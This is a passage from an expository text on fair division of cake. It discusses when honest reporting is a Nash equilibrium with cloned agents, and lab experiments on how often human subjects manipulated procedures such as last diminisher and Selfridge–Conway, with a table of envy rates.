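The proof that Nash equilibrium adds nothing assumes that honest agents could submit any combination of reports. Bei and colleagues study a setting where this assumption fails because every agent has exactly the same tastes as at least one other. They replace each of n agents with k identical ones, so nk agents share the cake.

With k ≥ 2 copies of each agent, splitting every interval between breakpoints equally makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, even if the order is fixed. If one agent hides a breakpoint, an honest copy still reports it, so the rule cuts there. The liar's density is then constant on every interval, so they get 1/(nk) of the cake's value, the same as if they had been honest.

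This doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy, since copies can remove a breakpoint by hiding it together. The result also requires the copies' values to change at exactly the same points. That is plausible for a shared server if many people's needs change on the hour, but much less so for a few heirs dividing a field.

Bei and colleagues show that if each agent must get a single interval and everyone else is honest, the gain from lying under any envy-free rule shrinks to zero as k, the number of copies of each agent, grows. The liar's piece can't be worth more than an honest copy's piece, or that copy would envy the liar. The liar therefore gets at most 1/k of their group's total value. As k grows, almost all pieces become short enough to lie between two neighbouring breakpoints. Envy-freeness then brings each group's total close to what it would get if the rule maximised the product of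 the original n agents' values, and one false report out of k hardly changes that total.

### What people did in the laboratory

Kyropoulou and colleagues tested eight combinations of procedure and group size in the experiment with 131 subjects and honest computer opponents. Groups of two used ordinary cut-and-choose and a symmetric version in which both agents mark a cut. Groups of three and four used the leftmost-leaves version of the moving knife and Banach and Knaster's last-diminisher procedure. Groups of three also used Selfridge–Conway, which is envy-free, and groups of four also used Even–Paz.

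In the last-diminisher procedure, one agent marks a piece, each of the others in turn may trim it, and the last to trim takes it. Whoever answers last can easily gain by lying. Suppose two agents share a cake, agent 1 has marked [0, 0.5], and agent 2 wants only [0, 0.4]. If agent 2 trims honestly, to [0, 0.2], they get half of what they want, but if they trim the piece only very slightly, they get everything they want.

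Ortega and Segal-Halevi report that subjects answered truthfully in 44 percent of cases under procedures that are not obviously manipulable, and in 31 percent under the others. With two opponents, truthful play was 29 percentage points more common under leftmost leaves than under last diminisher, and with three it was 16 points more common. Selfridge–Conway is an exception. Its cutter can obviously gain by making one piece worth nearly the whole cake and hoping to keep it, yet subjects were about as truthful under it as under the procedures that are not obviously manipulable. Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for this.

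Subjects became less honest as they learned their opponents' preferences, which fits the definitions based on risk, but they didn't always earn more. Some kept a habit that had worked under an earlier procedure, such as cutting a little further to the right, when they should have cut further to the left under the new one. Subjects often manipulated even the procedures where lying was risky. Part of this was probably exploration, because their opponents' tastes stayed the same from round to round and they could learn from a bad cut.

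The table shows how often the subjects ended up envying an opponent.

| Procedure | Share of cases with envy |
|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, subject cuts | 7% |
| Symmetric cut-and-choose | 18% |
| Selfridge–Conway | 28% |
| Procedures that are only proportional | over 50% |

An envy-free procedure thus lost its guarantee when people lied, but it still produced much less envy than a proportional one. More than 80 percent of subjects considered the envy-free procedures fair, compared with less than half for the proportional ones. The journal version of the study, by Kyropoulou and colleagues, reports two experiments and also concludes that the envy-free procedures are fairer.

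The opponents were computers programmed to be honest, so these figures describe a single liar among honest agents and don't measure how much envy there would be if everyone lied. The procedures tested did not include Bu and colleagues' own rules, which they suggest comparing with the moving knife and Even–Paz in the same way.
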